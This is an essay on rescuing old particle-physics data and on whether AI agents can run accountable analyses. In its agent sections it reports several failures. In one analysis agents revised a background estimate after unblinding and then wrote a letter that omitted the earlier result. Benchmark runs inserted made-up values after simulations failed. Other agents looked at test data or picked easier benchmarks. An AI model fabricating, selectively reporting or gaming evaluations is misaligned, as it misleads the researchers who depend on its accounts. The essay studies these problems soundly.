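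Jan Olsson, a JADE physicist who still worked at DESY, organised the copying. One difficulty was that the files relied on the order in which the mainframe stored its bytes. As two bytes, the number 1 is 00000000 00000001, and a computer that reads them in the opposite order gets 256. To convert the files, the physicists needed the source code of an old program library. DESY no longer had it, and when they tracked it down it would not compile. By the summer of 1997 they had solved these problems and copied the reconstructed data to 600 cartridges, but they left out the raw data. A member kept a second copy in an office, and in 2005 it was taken to Munich in an airline cabin trolley.

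Then it turned out that the luminosity files were missing. Luminosity measures how many chances the particles had to collide, and physicists need it to work out how common a process is. JADE's later analyses typically used 20,876 selected events from running at 35 GeV and 1,783 from running at 14 GeV, which makes the process look about twelve times as common at the higher energy. But the luminosity was 92.3 units at 35 GeV and only 1.46 units at 14 GeV:

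20,876 / 92.3 ≈ 226 events per unit, and 1,783 / 1.46 ≈ 1,221 events per unit

So the process is more than five times as common at the lower energy. A worldwide search among JADE's members found no copy of the files. Olsson eventually came across a printout at DESY, on green recycled paper and too faint to scan, so someone had to type in the numbers. A routine in the old software caught five typing errors.

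The physicists never found the program that simulated JADE's muon detector, but they revived almost everything else. Pedro Movilla Fernandez, a student of Bethke's in Aachen, worked on the software with Olsson, and they had it running by 1999. At first it needed IBM machines with the same byte order as the old mainframe, but from 2015 onwards Andrii Verbytskyi, in Munich, adapted it for Linux.

The revived data led to three doctoral theses and ten journal papers by 2013, most of them about the strong force, which binds quarks together. In PETRA's time, physicists estimated the force's strength as 0.14 ± 0.02 at an energy of 35 GeV, an uncertainty of 14%. The best later analysis of the JADE data gave 0.117 ± 0.005 at the reference energy of 91 GeV, an uncertainty of about 4%. The force gets weaker as the energy rises, and JADE's data alone now show this with 99% confidence.

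Nearly all of this improvement came from better theory. JADE's members had hardly used their data from 14 and 22 GeV, because the models of the 1980s described those data poorly. Models that physicists later tuned to LEP data at 91 GeV fitted the JADE data without adjustment. Most of the remaining uncertainty is also theoretical, so reanalysing the same collisions in another twenty years may give a better result.

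Akopov and colleagues say that the rescue took huge personal commitment and some luck. CPLEAR, a CERN experiment on the difference between matter and antimatter, lost all its raw data in 2001, when CERN was short of space and the roughly 10,000 cartridges containing the data were destroyed. DPHEP told European planners in *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (2025) that the heritage of complex experiments is "in general lost".

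### LEP, HERA and BaBar

The four experiments at CERN's Large Electron-Positron collider (LEP), which closed in 2000, are in better condition. *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Bellis, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) includes a report by Graham Wilson, who can run all the software of one of the four, OPAL, on a laptop. Wilson quickly reproduced a result from 2000, and has since found that electrons leave calorimeter clusters about 3% smaller than the simulation predicts. The simulation may contain too much material in front of the calorimeter. Whoever entered that material 30 years ago might be able to settle the question in a minute.

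AI agents have reanalysed LEP data too, although missing calibrations limited them. Even experienced users can be unsure what still exists. *Analysis note* (2025), a study of data from the DELPHI experiment, states that the simulation software of the neighbouring ALEPH experiment was not preserved, but Basaglia and colleagues describe it as still working on suitable systems.

The files themselves are not entirely safe. DELPHI has lost the original record of the first pair of W bosons seen at an electron–positron collider, though its physicists found a copy inside another file. CERN keeps all its copies of the LEP data in one building, so DELPHI has begun storing another set in the Czech Republic. DELPHI also warns users that most of its software experts moved on long ago and that it cannot guarantee support.

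H1 and ZEUS, two experiments at DESY's HERA collider, stopped taking data in 2007 and have preserved their data in different ways. ZEUS converted its data to simple files that standard software can read, and these have needed almost no maintenance since 2006. H1 chose level 4 preservation, so it has repeatedly had to modernise its programs, but its members can still simulate the whole detector. H1 also accepts new members, and its author list has grown since 2019, partly because physicists preparing for a future electron–ion collider have joined. They can learn directly from people who ran the experiment instead of relying only on an archive.

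BaBar, which studied bottom quarks in California until 2008, has kept its data but may lose the means to use them. Its laboratory ended support in 2021, and the collaboration moved its analysis system to Victoria in Canada. Nearly all the machines are 10 to 20 years old, and several have failed. Older members are retiring or have become unreachable. The system still works, and BaBar has published 12 analyses since 2022, but the collaboration has no money to replace the system. In May 2026 its council voted unanimously to look for a permanent, public home for everything. Bellis and colleagues point out that outsiders would need a large computing system to run BaBar's old software, so publishing the files alone would not be enough.

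### Analyses that can run again

The LHC experiments have started earlier, releasing data through the CERN Open Data portal since 2014, along with software, examples and a record of how they produced each dataset. CMS normally publishes half of its data after six years and the rest within ten. Outsiders have used CMS data to write roughly as many papers as one of the collaboration's own working groups. But CMS has found that good files and descriptions aren't enough, so it runs workshops to teach newcomers how to select events and estimate backgrounds.

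CERN's REANA system preserves an analysis in a form a computer can run. Physicists specify the input data, the code, the order of the steps, and a "container" that holds the operating system and libraries for each step. Years later, someone else can run the whole analysis without knowing how to set it up.

ATLAS reuses preserved searches to test new theories, a method called RECAST. Suppose physicists expected 10 background events in a search and found 12. A theorist later proposes a particle that the original team never considered. Physicists simulate the particle, pass the simulated events through the preserved selection, and find that it should have added 15 events. They add these to the original background estimate, which they don't have to redo, and get 25 expected events. The chance of seeing 12 or fewer would then have been only about 0.3%, so the theory is probably wrong.

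Rerunning an old analysis with the same code to search for a new particle keeps any wrong assumption in the original. The criteria for selecting events may also be unsuitable for that particle, and recognizing this requires someone who understands why the team chose them.

On 12 February 2026, ATLAS issued a new data preservation policy, following versions approved in 2013 and 2015. CERN's *ATLAS PUB Notes* describes it as covering the preservation of data in common formats, and mentions both data that nobody can reproduce and derived data. Physicists can regenerate derived data for as long as the software and calibrations work, but they can't recover a lost record of a collision. ATLAS plans to begin releasing research-quality data within five years of the end of each data-taking period, and to publish the raw data only after the experiment closes.

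ATLAS also preserves its data by keeping them in use. In 2022 it finished reprocessing all the collisions from 2015 to 2018 with new software, so that members could analyse them together with later collisions. This took a major effort, but the people who understood the old detector conditions were still there to help.

### A proof of ten thousand pages

The classification of finite simple groups suggests that even a mathematical proof, which needs no detector or calibration, does not always survive on paper. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups do not break down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers have no smaller factors. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers by about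 100 authors, and hardly anyone has ever understood all of it.

Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work on classifying the finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. But one case depended on a manuscript of about 800 pages that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. For two decades mathematicians had relied on a theorem that was true but not fully proved, and many did not know about the gap.

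Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had meanwhile started a second-generation proof, which collects the argument in one series of books and should be about half as long as the first. They were in a hurry because the specialists were getting older and few young mathematicians wanted to enter a field whose main problem looked solved. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared, and the others published the tenth in 2023.

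Computers can check that a mathematical proof has no gaps, even if nobody remembers how it works. In 2012 Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a computer-checked proof of an important early step in the classification of finite simple groups. No comparable check exists for an experiment, because a program that runs perfectly may still describe the detector incorrectly.

### When nobody can explain a part

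A result can plausibly remain known after the last person who could explain part of it has died, if competent people reviewed that part at the time and nobody has since found a reason to doubt it. The ATLAS result whose analyst left for a job in finance is a similar case. Likewise, a mathematician who has forgotten a proof can still know the theorem because they remember checking it.

But to answer a serious objection, someone has to relearn the missing part, and what is left may not be enough for that. Movilla Fernandez and Verbytskyi became experts on JADE years after it closed, so physicists can still defend or correct most of its results. However, they can't defend or correct a result that depended on the lost muon simulation. If someone challenged such a result, they would have to rely on evidence from other experiments.

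Fermilab declared the CDF experiment completed in 2021, a year before CDF's still unexplained measurement of the W boson mass came out. Basaglia and colleagues report that the data are on tape at Fermilab and in Italy, but that there are no plans to maintain a facility for analysing them. Many of the people who made the measurement can presumably still answer questions. After they retire, physicists will probably keep leaving CDF's value out of the average without ever learning what was wrong with it.

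## Machine learning and AI agents inside physics analyses

Some parts of an analysis are hard to explain even while the people who built them are still around. Many LHC results rely on neural networks, which learn from examples, so nobody writes down the rules they end up with. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque if people cannot follow its steps well enough to see why its output is right. More recently, physicists have started testing AI agents, systems built on language models that plan and carry out many-step work, and have given some of them whole analyses to do.

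### Recognising jets from bottom quarks

Most Higgs bosons decay to two bottom quarks, each of which produces a jet. To study these decays, ATLAS physicists have to pick out such "b-jets" from the far more common jets that lighter quarks and gluons produce. A particle containing a bottom quark usually travels a few millimetres before it decays, so some of the tracks in a b-jet start slightly away from the collision point.

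ATLAS currently does this with a network called GN2, which *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (2026) describes. GN2 is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. For each jet it estimates the probability that the jet came from a bottom quark (p_b), a charm quark (p_c), a tau lepton (p_τ) or something lighter (p_u). Physicists combine the four into one score:

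D = ln[p_b / (0.2p_c + 0.01p_τ + 0.79p_u)]

The weights were chosen to reject the most background in simulated events. A jet with p_b = 0.90 and probabilities of 0.05 each for charm and light scores ln(0.90/0.0495), or about 2.9. Any jet that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a b-jet.

GN2 was also trained to predict where each track came from and which tracks started at the same point. This makes the network more accurate and gives physicists extra predictions to inspect, but those predictions do not explain why a particular jet got its score.

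*Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) compares GN2 with its predecessor on real collisions, with both set to catch 70% of b-jets. GN2 reduced the number of charm jets mistaken for b-jets by a factor of 3.5 and the number of light jets by a factor of 1.8. ATLAS has since developed GN3, which also uses neutral particles. According to *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026), GN3 improves on GN2 by a factor of about 1.8 for charm jets and 2.3 for light jets.

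### Measuring errors without following the reasoning

Real jets have no labels, so physicists need a sample in which other evidence shows what most of the jets are. They can get one from top quarks, nearly all of which decay to a W boson and a bottom quark. The ATLAS team selected events with one electron, one muon of opposite charge and exactly two jets, requirements that do not use GN2. Only a small share of top-quark pairs decay this way, but those that do are easier to distinguish from other processes.

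Suppose such a sample contains 8,000 b-jets and 2,000 other jets, and the network tags 5,460 of them. If it wrongly tags 1% of the others, 20 of the tags are mistakes, and the efficiency for b-jets is

(5,460 − 20)/8,000 = 0.68

If the simulation predicted 0.70, physicists multiply the simulated efficiency by 0.68/0.70, or about 0.97, in their analyses.

The real measurement was harder because both jets were b-jets in only about 58% of the events in the main sample. The team paired each jet with the electron or muon that seemed to come from the same top quark. A correct pair rarely has a combined mass above 150 GeV, so the team used events with heavier pairs as control samples, which had a higher proportion of non-b-jets. A single fit then determined 20 efficiencies and 40 corrections to the mix of jets.

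The correction factors ranged from 0.9 to 1.3. Their uncertainties were about 1% for moderate-momentum jets with the highest scores, but as much as 25% for low-momentum jets with the lowest scores. A separate calibration showed that over most of the score range, GN2 mistakes other jets for b-jets 1.3 to 1.5 times as often as the simulation predicts. Relying on the simulation alone would therefore underestimate this background by up to a third.

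Physicists can therefore know how often GN2 is wrong without knowing how it works, much as they use Z bosons to measure the photon selection. But these error rates are averages over ordinary jets with transverse momenta between 20 and 400 GeV. Physicists searching for a new particle that produces unusual jets could not assume that the same rates apply. Someone who understands both the jets and the calibration would have to decide whether the jets are ordinary enough.

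The method also depends on GN2 making the same kind of decision millions of times. An agent that designs an analysis makes many different decisions, most of them only once, so physicists have no comparable sample for measuring how often it is wrong.

### Ten hours per analysis

*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, by Eric Moreno and colleagues at MIT and CERN, reports the most ambitious test of such agents so far. The team gave agents public data from CMS and from ALEPH, one of the LEP experiments, and had them produce six analyses. An orchestrating agent assigned the work, and each phase had to pass a review before the next began.

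| Phase | What the agents do | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Search the literature, plan the event selection, list uncertainties, decide what to hide | Four agents |
| Exploration | Inspect the data and simulation | The working agent and a plot checker |
| Processing | Select events and estimate backgrounds | One reviewer and a plot checker |
| Expected results | Evaluate uncertainties and test the fit on artificial data | Five reviewers and an arbiter |
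| Partial unblinding | Run everything on 10% of the hidden data | The same panel, then a human |
| Full unblinding | Run everything on all the data | One reviewer and a plot checker |
| Documentation | Write the final note | Six reviewers and an arbiter |

The "physics reviewer" sees only the original request and the work, so it has to judge them as an outside referee would. A "critical reviewer" compares the work with the framework's rules and with published analyses, and a "constructive reviewer" suggests improvements. The plot checker runs coded tests, such as checking that no efficiency exceeds 100%. Other reviewers check the references and the layout. The arbiter reads all the reviews and passes the work, sends it back, or refers it to a human, but it may not play down the plot checker's most serious warnings.

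All the working agents, reviewers and arbiters ran on one model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they may miss the same errors. They start with no memory of earlier work, which at least keeps reviewers from favoring plans they helped to make.

The human becomes involved after the test on 10% of the data, and can approve full unblinding, ask for changes or stop the analysis. They get a summary, a checklist and the locations of all the files. Someone who reads only the summary would rely on the agents' own account of their work.

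Each analysis took roughly ten hours, including waits for usage limits, on a subscription costing about $200 a month. CMS members spent about four months reviewing their search for three W or Z bosons. In that time, one subscription running continuously could produce nearly 300 analyses, far more than a collaboration could review with the same care.

Moreno and colleagues say that their prompts specified only the goal and the location of the data, but this describes some prompts better than others. The prompt for the Higgs analysis included choices that a supervisor might make for a student, telling the agents to add a particular event category, estimate one background from a particular region of the data, and set the uncertainty on another background at 10–15%.

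### Eight of nine values

The agents' analyses gave nine numbers that Moreno and colleagues could compare with a published reference. The last column shows the agents' uncertainty divided by that of the reference.

| Quantity | Reference | Agents | Difference in sigma | Ratio of uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z mass (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 | 13 |
| Z width (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4 | 3 |
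| Peak rate of Z decays to quarks (nanobarns) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | +1.3 | 12 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7 | 21 |
| Bottom-quark share of Z decays to quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 | 16 |
| Bottom-quark asymmetry | 0.093 ± 0.005 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | −0.9 | 5 |
| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | +0.8 | 5 |
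| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 | 22 |
| Higgs signal strength, tau decays | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 | 3 |

Eight of the nine values are within two sigma of the reference, but most have uncertainties so large that they were very unlikely to fall outside that range. The agents' value for the strong force is almost 10% too low and passes only because its uncertainty is 22 times the reference's. The one value that failed is the Z width, which measures how quickly the Z boson decays. Of the eight ALEPH values, it had the smallest uncertainty relative to the reference's. It would have passed easily with an uncertainty 13 times the reference's, like that of the Z mass.

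In their note, the agents trace the error in the width to the event selection. They had not properly corrected for how its efficiency changed at collision energies away from the Z peak, and the width depends on comparing data at those energies with data at the peak. The agents found the likely cause but did not fix it, a pattern that Moreno and colleagues call the most characteristic feature of the agents' working style. Some of the missing fixes would have needed a further study almost as large as the analysis itself.

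The agents also had access to the expected results. Those working on ALEPH data could search 575 of the experiment's papers, conference reports and theses, and the Higgs prompt cited the CMS publications. The framework hid part of the data but not the expected results, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than it would be for a new measurement.

### A background changed after unblinding

In the Higgs analysis, the agents looked for Higgs bosons decaying to two tau leptons and measured the signal strength, which the Standard Model predicts to be 1. Their first fit to the unblinded data gave 0.34 ± 1.20.

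Pairs of top quarks can imitate this signal. The fit let their number vary by 35% around the simulated value, a range that was not based on any measurement. The agents had measured this background in events with b-jets but had not included the measurement in the fit. When they included it, the estimated number of top-quark events was about 35% below the simulated value, with an uncertainty of 12%. The signal strength moved to 1.20 ± 1.13, much closer to both the Standard Model prediction and the published value.

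The new treatment is clearly better because it replaces a guess with a measurement. But the agents might not have revisited the background if the first fit had given 1.0, and blind analysis is meant to prevent this kind of stopping bias. The shift of 0.86 is smaller than the agents' uncertainty but twice the total uncertainty of the published CMS result. In a more precise analysis, a late change of that size could turn a disagreement with theory into an agreement.

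Klein and Roodman would allow such a correction if the paper disclosed it. Moreno and colleagues disclose it and recommend that human reviewers check this kind of sensitivity. However, the agents condensed the analysis into a short journal-style letter, which gives 1.20 without mentioning 0.34. Someone who read only the letter would not learn that the treatment had changed after unblinding. The framework also assigns fewer reviewers to the full unblinding than to the steps just before it, although the whole panel reads the final note.

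A second fault was in the agents' code for testing how well the fit described the data. The test should have given a p-value, the probability of a fit at least this bad if the model is correct, but it gave about 0.99 for every fit. For correct models, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so three independent fits would all reach 0.99 only about once in a million tries. An experienced physicist would probably have been suspicious. The agents eventually replaced the test with a standard one, which gave 0.065, a narrow pass.

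Rebuilding the fit in Combine, the statistical software that CMS uses, gave nearly the same signal strength, which is good evidence that the agents' calculation was right. But the rebuilt fit contains the same backgrounds and uncertainties, so it could not have shown whether any of them were badly chosen.

The team also repeated the Higgs analysis with two other models. Like Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 gave a value near or somewhat above the Standard Model's, while Claude Fable 5 gave a negative value. The uncertainties are so large that all three values are compatible with the prediction. Since the runs used the same data, much of the spread presumably comes from the agents' choices. But each model ran only once, and the same model can make different choices from the same prompt, so the comparison cannot show which model is better.

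### A result with nothing to compare it to

One of the ALEPH analyses may be the first to measure the Lund jet plane in collisions of electrons and positrons. Moreno and colleagues know of no earlier measurement. As a quark flies out of a collision, it radiates gluons, which leave a branching pattern in the jet. The Lund jet plane maps these branchings by their angle and transverse momentum. Experiments at the LHC had already measured it in proton collisions, which produce much more debris from other processes.

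The agents used about 1.3 million events from 1994, split each in half, and found an average of 4.751 ± 0.224 branchings per half. Modern simulations predict 9 to 18% fewer. The first draft claimed that the data excluded these simulations "at high significance". The reviewing agents found that this was a serious overstatement based on an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties, and the final version drops the claim.

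It could not remove the largest uncertainty, about 3%, which comes from correcting the data for detector effects using only one simulation. Physicists would normally repeat the correction with another simulation, but the archive has only one with a full model of the detector. The Moreno team therefore presents the result as a candidate for others to check. A human team using the same archive would face the same problem.

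### Closer supervision and harder tests

In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) also used ALEPH data from 1994, but kept physicists involved throughout. They measured thrust, which describes how closely the particles from a collision line up along one axis. Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote all the analysis code, and a physicist had to approve the event selection, the correction for detector effects, the treatment of uncertainties and the interpretation.

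On inspection, the plots showed an excess of particles in one direction, which the team traced to a region of the detector before going on. The result agreed well with ALEPH's published one except where the particles lined up almost perfectly. Badea and colleagues found that experts often had expectations, such as about sensible bin sizes, that they had never told the agents. In Collins's terms, this was relational tacit knowledge, and the experts had to spell it out as the work went on.

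A system called DrSai works with the internal software of BESIII, a running experiment in Beijing. In *DrSai* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), six agents measured how often a particle called the J/ψ decays in various ways by filling in code templates that experts had written. The test used simulated collisions with known answers, and the agents' results for ten benchmark decays agreed well with those answers overall.

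DrSai did less well on two further decays, which produce extra pions. For one of them it found a rate of 0.986 in a thousand, against a true rate of 0.638, an error of more than four sigma by its own estimate. In real data, there would have been no known true rate to reveal the mistake, which He and colleagues attribute to background that distorted the efficiency. DrSai also does not yet estimate several uncertainties that a BESIII publication would need, including those from backgrounds that look like the signal and from the choice of fit. The team says work on real analyses is in progress.

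The most systematic comparison is Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Collider-Bench*. Agents had to predict how many events from hypothetical new particles would pass the selections in four published CMS searches, using only public papers and software. There were ten tasks, and each of six agents tried each task three times. The score d compares the predicted counts ŷ with the correct counts y across all bins:

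d = √[Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σy²]

An agent that gets the shape of the distribution exactly right but the total 40% too high scores 0.4 and fails, because the limit was 0.33, the worst score of a physicist working with Claude Opus 4.7. No agent reliably stayed within this limit. The agents were better at shapes than at totals, often because they used the wrong production rate or failed to carry it through to the final count.

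A language model also checked where the numbers came from. It judged that results were fabricated in 6% of the 364 runs, for example by inserting made-up values after a simulation failed. Nearly all of these runs used smaller or cheaper models. In one run, Opus 4.7 correctly diagnosed an error and repaired the code, but ran out of time and submitted the numbers from the faulty version. Faroughy and colleagues tested the models available in spring 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

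An agent's performance depends on its model, its tools and its "harness", the software that manages its memory, instructions and retries. In *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) list about 30 systems in particle physics. Most of these systems bundle the parts together, so it is hard to tell what makes one better than another. The researchers want developers to vary one part at a time, repeat each test and keep complete records.

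Menzo and colleagues also point out that an agent may combine programs from groups with different conventions without detecting the mismatch. They propose that each program carry a machine-readable statement of its assumptions and range of validity. Such statements would help human groups too, but would cover only the assumptions that specialists thought to write down.

### Inside a working collaboration

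Tests on public data can make agents look worse than they would inside a collaboration. Public releases often lack calibrations and contain only part of the data, which accounts for some of the large uncertainties in the Moreno study. Members of CMS or ATLAS could give an agent their internal notes and the latest corrections, and answer its questions.

The same tests can also make agents look better than they would in a running experiment. ALEPH's members have had decades to find their detector's faults and write about them. In a running experiment, a detector may develop a fault that nobody has described yet. A physicist may solve the problem by remembering an odd plot from last month's meeting or by knowing which colleague to call. Internal reviews are mostly confidential, so agents cannot have learned much from them about how analyses typically go wrong.

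Collaborations have begun to use agents for other work. The survey by Menzo and colleagues includes Archi, a CMS operations agent that searches documents and uses live tools. BESIII allows only its members to use the agent DrSai because the experiment's data are confidential.

Rules about access leave open how to review what an agent produces. Moreno and colleagues want collaborations to require disclosure of AI involvement, to say who is responsible for the results, and to consider having someone independently redo the key steps. They insist that humans must answer for mistakes. They also warn that an analysis with a subtle error may be worse than no analysis, because it looks trustworthy.

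A collaboration could learn more by having agents and a human team make the same new measurement and comparing their results under secret offsets, as the muon experiment did with its analysis teams. Repeating the agents' analysis several times would also show how much their choices vary.

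## Whether AI contributors break the rule that someone accountable understands each part

If agents and a human team got the same answer under secret offsets, a collaboration would have good evidence that the agents' analysis was right. Some members might still refuse to sign it. Big experiments seem to follow an unwritten rule that nobody has to understand the whole, but each part needs an accountable person who understands it. An accountable person is someone others can ask to explain, defend or correct the work, and who bears consequences for it. An agent can often explain and correct its code, but it bears no consequences, and the physicist who started it may not know what it did.

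### Did the rule ever hold?

Strictly speaking, the rule that someone accountable understands each part did not hold even before AI contributors. Nobody can now explain JADE's lost muon simulation, but physicists have not thrown out JADE's results for that reason. A student who inherits an analysis can run the code for years without reading most of it. When many people have changed a program, each may have understood their own lines while nobody understood how all the lines worked together.

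Physicists also buy parts. The engineers who designed a commercial chip or a GPS receiver presumably understand it, but they don't sign the paper, and their company may keep the design secret. The physicists test the part and rely on it if it passes. Even the people who build something may understand it only partly, as the builders of the TEA laser did.

A weaker rule still holds in these cases. When a collaboration approved a result, someone had chosen each part, could have explained why, and would have been to blame for a careless choice. That person may since have left or died. AI would break this weaker rule if no such person had ever existed for some parts of a result.

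### Koskinen's argument

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that AI has already broken the usual account of trust in science. The argument has six steps:

1. Scientists often depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check.
2. They can accept this because they can trust those colleagues, who are responsible for what they do, and because research communities train and police their members.
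3. Scientists also depend on instruments they don't understand. Here they trust the people who designed and built the instrument, and who do understand it.
4. For many AI systems there are no such people, because even the developers cannot follow how the system reaches its results.
5. The system cannot take responsibility either, so scientists can rely on it but not trust it.
6. Scientists therefore depend opaquely on something that the usual account of trust does not cover.

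Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of AI-based science, not that the science is wrong.

The fourth step uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of essential opacity. People can often learn how an opaque process works, but a process is *essentially* opaque if human limits make it impossible for them ever to know everything relevant about it. Humphreys, writing in 2009, had computer simulations in mind. A person checking one operation per second would need about 32,000 years to check a simulation that performs a trillion operations.

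By that standard the rule broke long before anyone used AI agents, because every large detector simulation has too many operations for a person to follow. But a programmer can say what any line of a simulation is for and try it on a small example, which people can seldom do for a single number inside a neural network like GN2. This difference matters more for Koskinen's argument than the number of operations does.

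Koskinen's example is a small, colourful sticker designed by Tom Brown and colleagues. When the sticker appears in a photograph, image classifiers label the picture a toaster, whatever else it shows. The designers could exploit this weakness without being entirely sure why the sticker works.

An agent that writes analysis code differs because a physicist can read the code, even though the model that wrote it is opaque. Koskinen accepts the partial opacity of scientists' own minds because scientists have to justify a claim publicly, however they came to think of it. Koskinen also agrees with Eamon Duede that an opaque system may suggest a hypothesis if people then justify it without the system's help. By the same reasoning, a collaboration could accept an agent's background estimate once a physicist had checked the grounds for it. Koskinen's argument about opacity still applies fully where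 nobody checks, or where the system's output is itself part of the evidence, as GN2's scores are.

### Testing, guarantors and extended minds

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that scientists may rely on an opaque process if it consistently gives reliable results. They listed four kinds of evidence for that reliability: verification and validation, checks that a result survives changes in the assumptions, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. ATLAS relies on GN2 in roughly this way.

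Koskinen accepts that this describes current practice well, but objects that Durán and Formanek do not distinguish trust from reliance or say who is responsible. The objection shows that testing cannot rescue the usual account of trust, but scientists may still be right to rely on a well-tested system, and anyone who agrees with Machery that science never needed trust can give up that account. The more serious problem is that tests cover only cases like the ones tested, so a classifier could pass every ordinary test and still mistake the sticker for a toaster.

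Hosseini, Murad and Resnik offer another reply in an essay for the *Hastings Center Report*. They suggest that research teams name an "AI guarantor" to oversee AI contributions and take responsibility for their integrity. Koskinen's argument implies the objection that responsibility has to be informed, and nobody can be fully informed about an essentially opaque system. The ATLAS spokesperson also answers for work they cannot judge, but can ask a specialist who can. A guarantor who has only read an agent's summary may have nobody to ask except another agent. One who has read the code and redone the key steps is about as well placed as a convener, so how much of the work the guarantor has gone through matters much more than the title.

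Some philosophers would treat the scientist and the machine as one extended agent, with the human taking responsibility for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require that the human be able to respond if something goes wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist would notice if a classifier labeled a seagull a toaster, but would not notice a subtler mistake. Andy Clark drops the requirement, because people do not monitor their own memories either. But Clark also holds that a tool becomes part of someone's mind only if they accept its output more or less automatically, and scientists who use opaque AI keep testing it. Koskinen adds that science has stricter standards than everyday life, since historians do not accept recollections without question. These answers are convincing, and calling a physicist and an AI agent a single thinker does not help the physicist answer questions about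 the analysis.

### Who may sign

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several papers named it as a co-author. Most journals and publishers have since banned the practice. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argue that the ban should cover research agents too, because authors must be able to consent to publication and take moral responsibility for the work. They compare an agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent who should have been watching is to blame.

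Scientists who use agents have three duties, on their view:

- to oversee the agent throughout, as they would a graduate student who will make some mistakes
- to disclose what the agent did, with details such as the model and its version
- to answer for the work after publication, which includes correcting errors and facing any allegations of misconduct

The last duty is strict, since a supervisor does not usually take full blame for a student's misconduct. Resnik and colleagues admit this, but think it would be indefensible for nobody to be responsible. American rules already allow a finding of misconduct against someone who was reckless, and Resnik's group considers it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing its output.

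One objection is that if an AI agent does almost everything, no human will have done enough to count as an author. Resnik and colleagues answer that the humans should then do more, such as auditing the data or repeating some of the work, and preferably be involved from the start. Someone who only made the unblinding decision, like the human in the Moreno framework, would hardly qualify.

These rules ensure that someone bears the consequences of a mistake, but not that anyone understands the work. Disclosure helps less than it might because journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, as Trattner (2026) points out in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*. Trattner proposes a short record kept during the work, from which a reader could learn, for instance, that agents had changed a background estimate after unblinding. Sarah Demers,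 who works on the Mu2e experiment at Fermilab, is leading the American Physical Society's effort to write a policy statement on AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026).

Scientists seem to want more than a person to hold accountable. Ai2, an institute that develops AI models and scientific tools, interviewed 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. Their concerns were about validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several checked AI answers against the original publications. They also wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method, and which files it had opened, none of which the answer alone could show. A talk on *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* supports their concern. It described systems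 that looked at test data during training and chose easier benchmarks, which a reader could not tell from the final score.

The interviewees disagreed about which tasks to hand over to AI. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* reports that one biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. The 17 interviewees came from a network Ai2 already had, so the study can show some scientists' worries but not how common each one is.

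### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can now use formal proofs to establish that a result is correct without anyone understanding why it is true. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking.

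On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found working with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. It limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof itself exists only as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Someone reading a line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 24 years to finish.

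The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had to answer four questions, which the table compares with the equivalent questions about a measurement.

| Question | Riemann Hypothesis | A measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim stated correctly? | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib | Physicists have to define what they measured |
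| Does the code run? | Dozens of people compiled it | Others can rerun a well-preserved analysis |
| Does the code address that claim? | Two independent programs compared the statements | Physicists can compare the code with the written method |
| Is every step valid? | Several independent checkers accepted the proof | A program can check the calculation, but not whether the calibration is right |

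In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one of the checking programs took about 28 minutes to go through the whole proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so a model from the family that helped write the proof also helped test it. This matters little, because the checking programs produced the verdict and other people ran them too.

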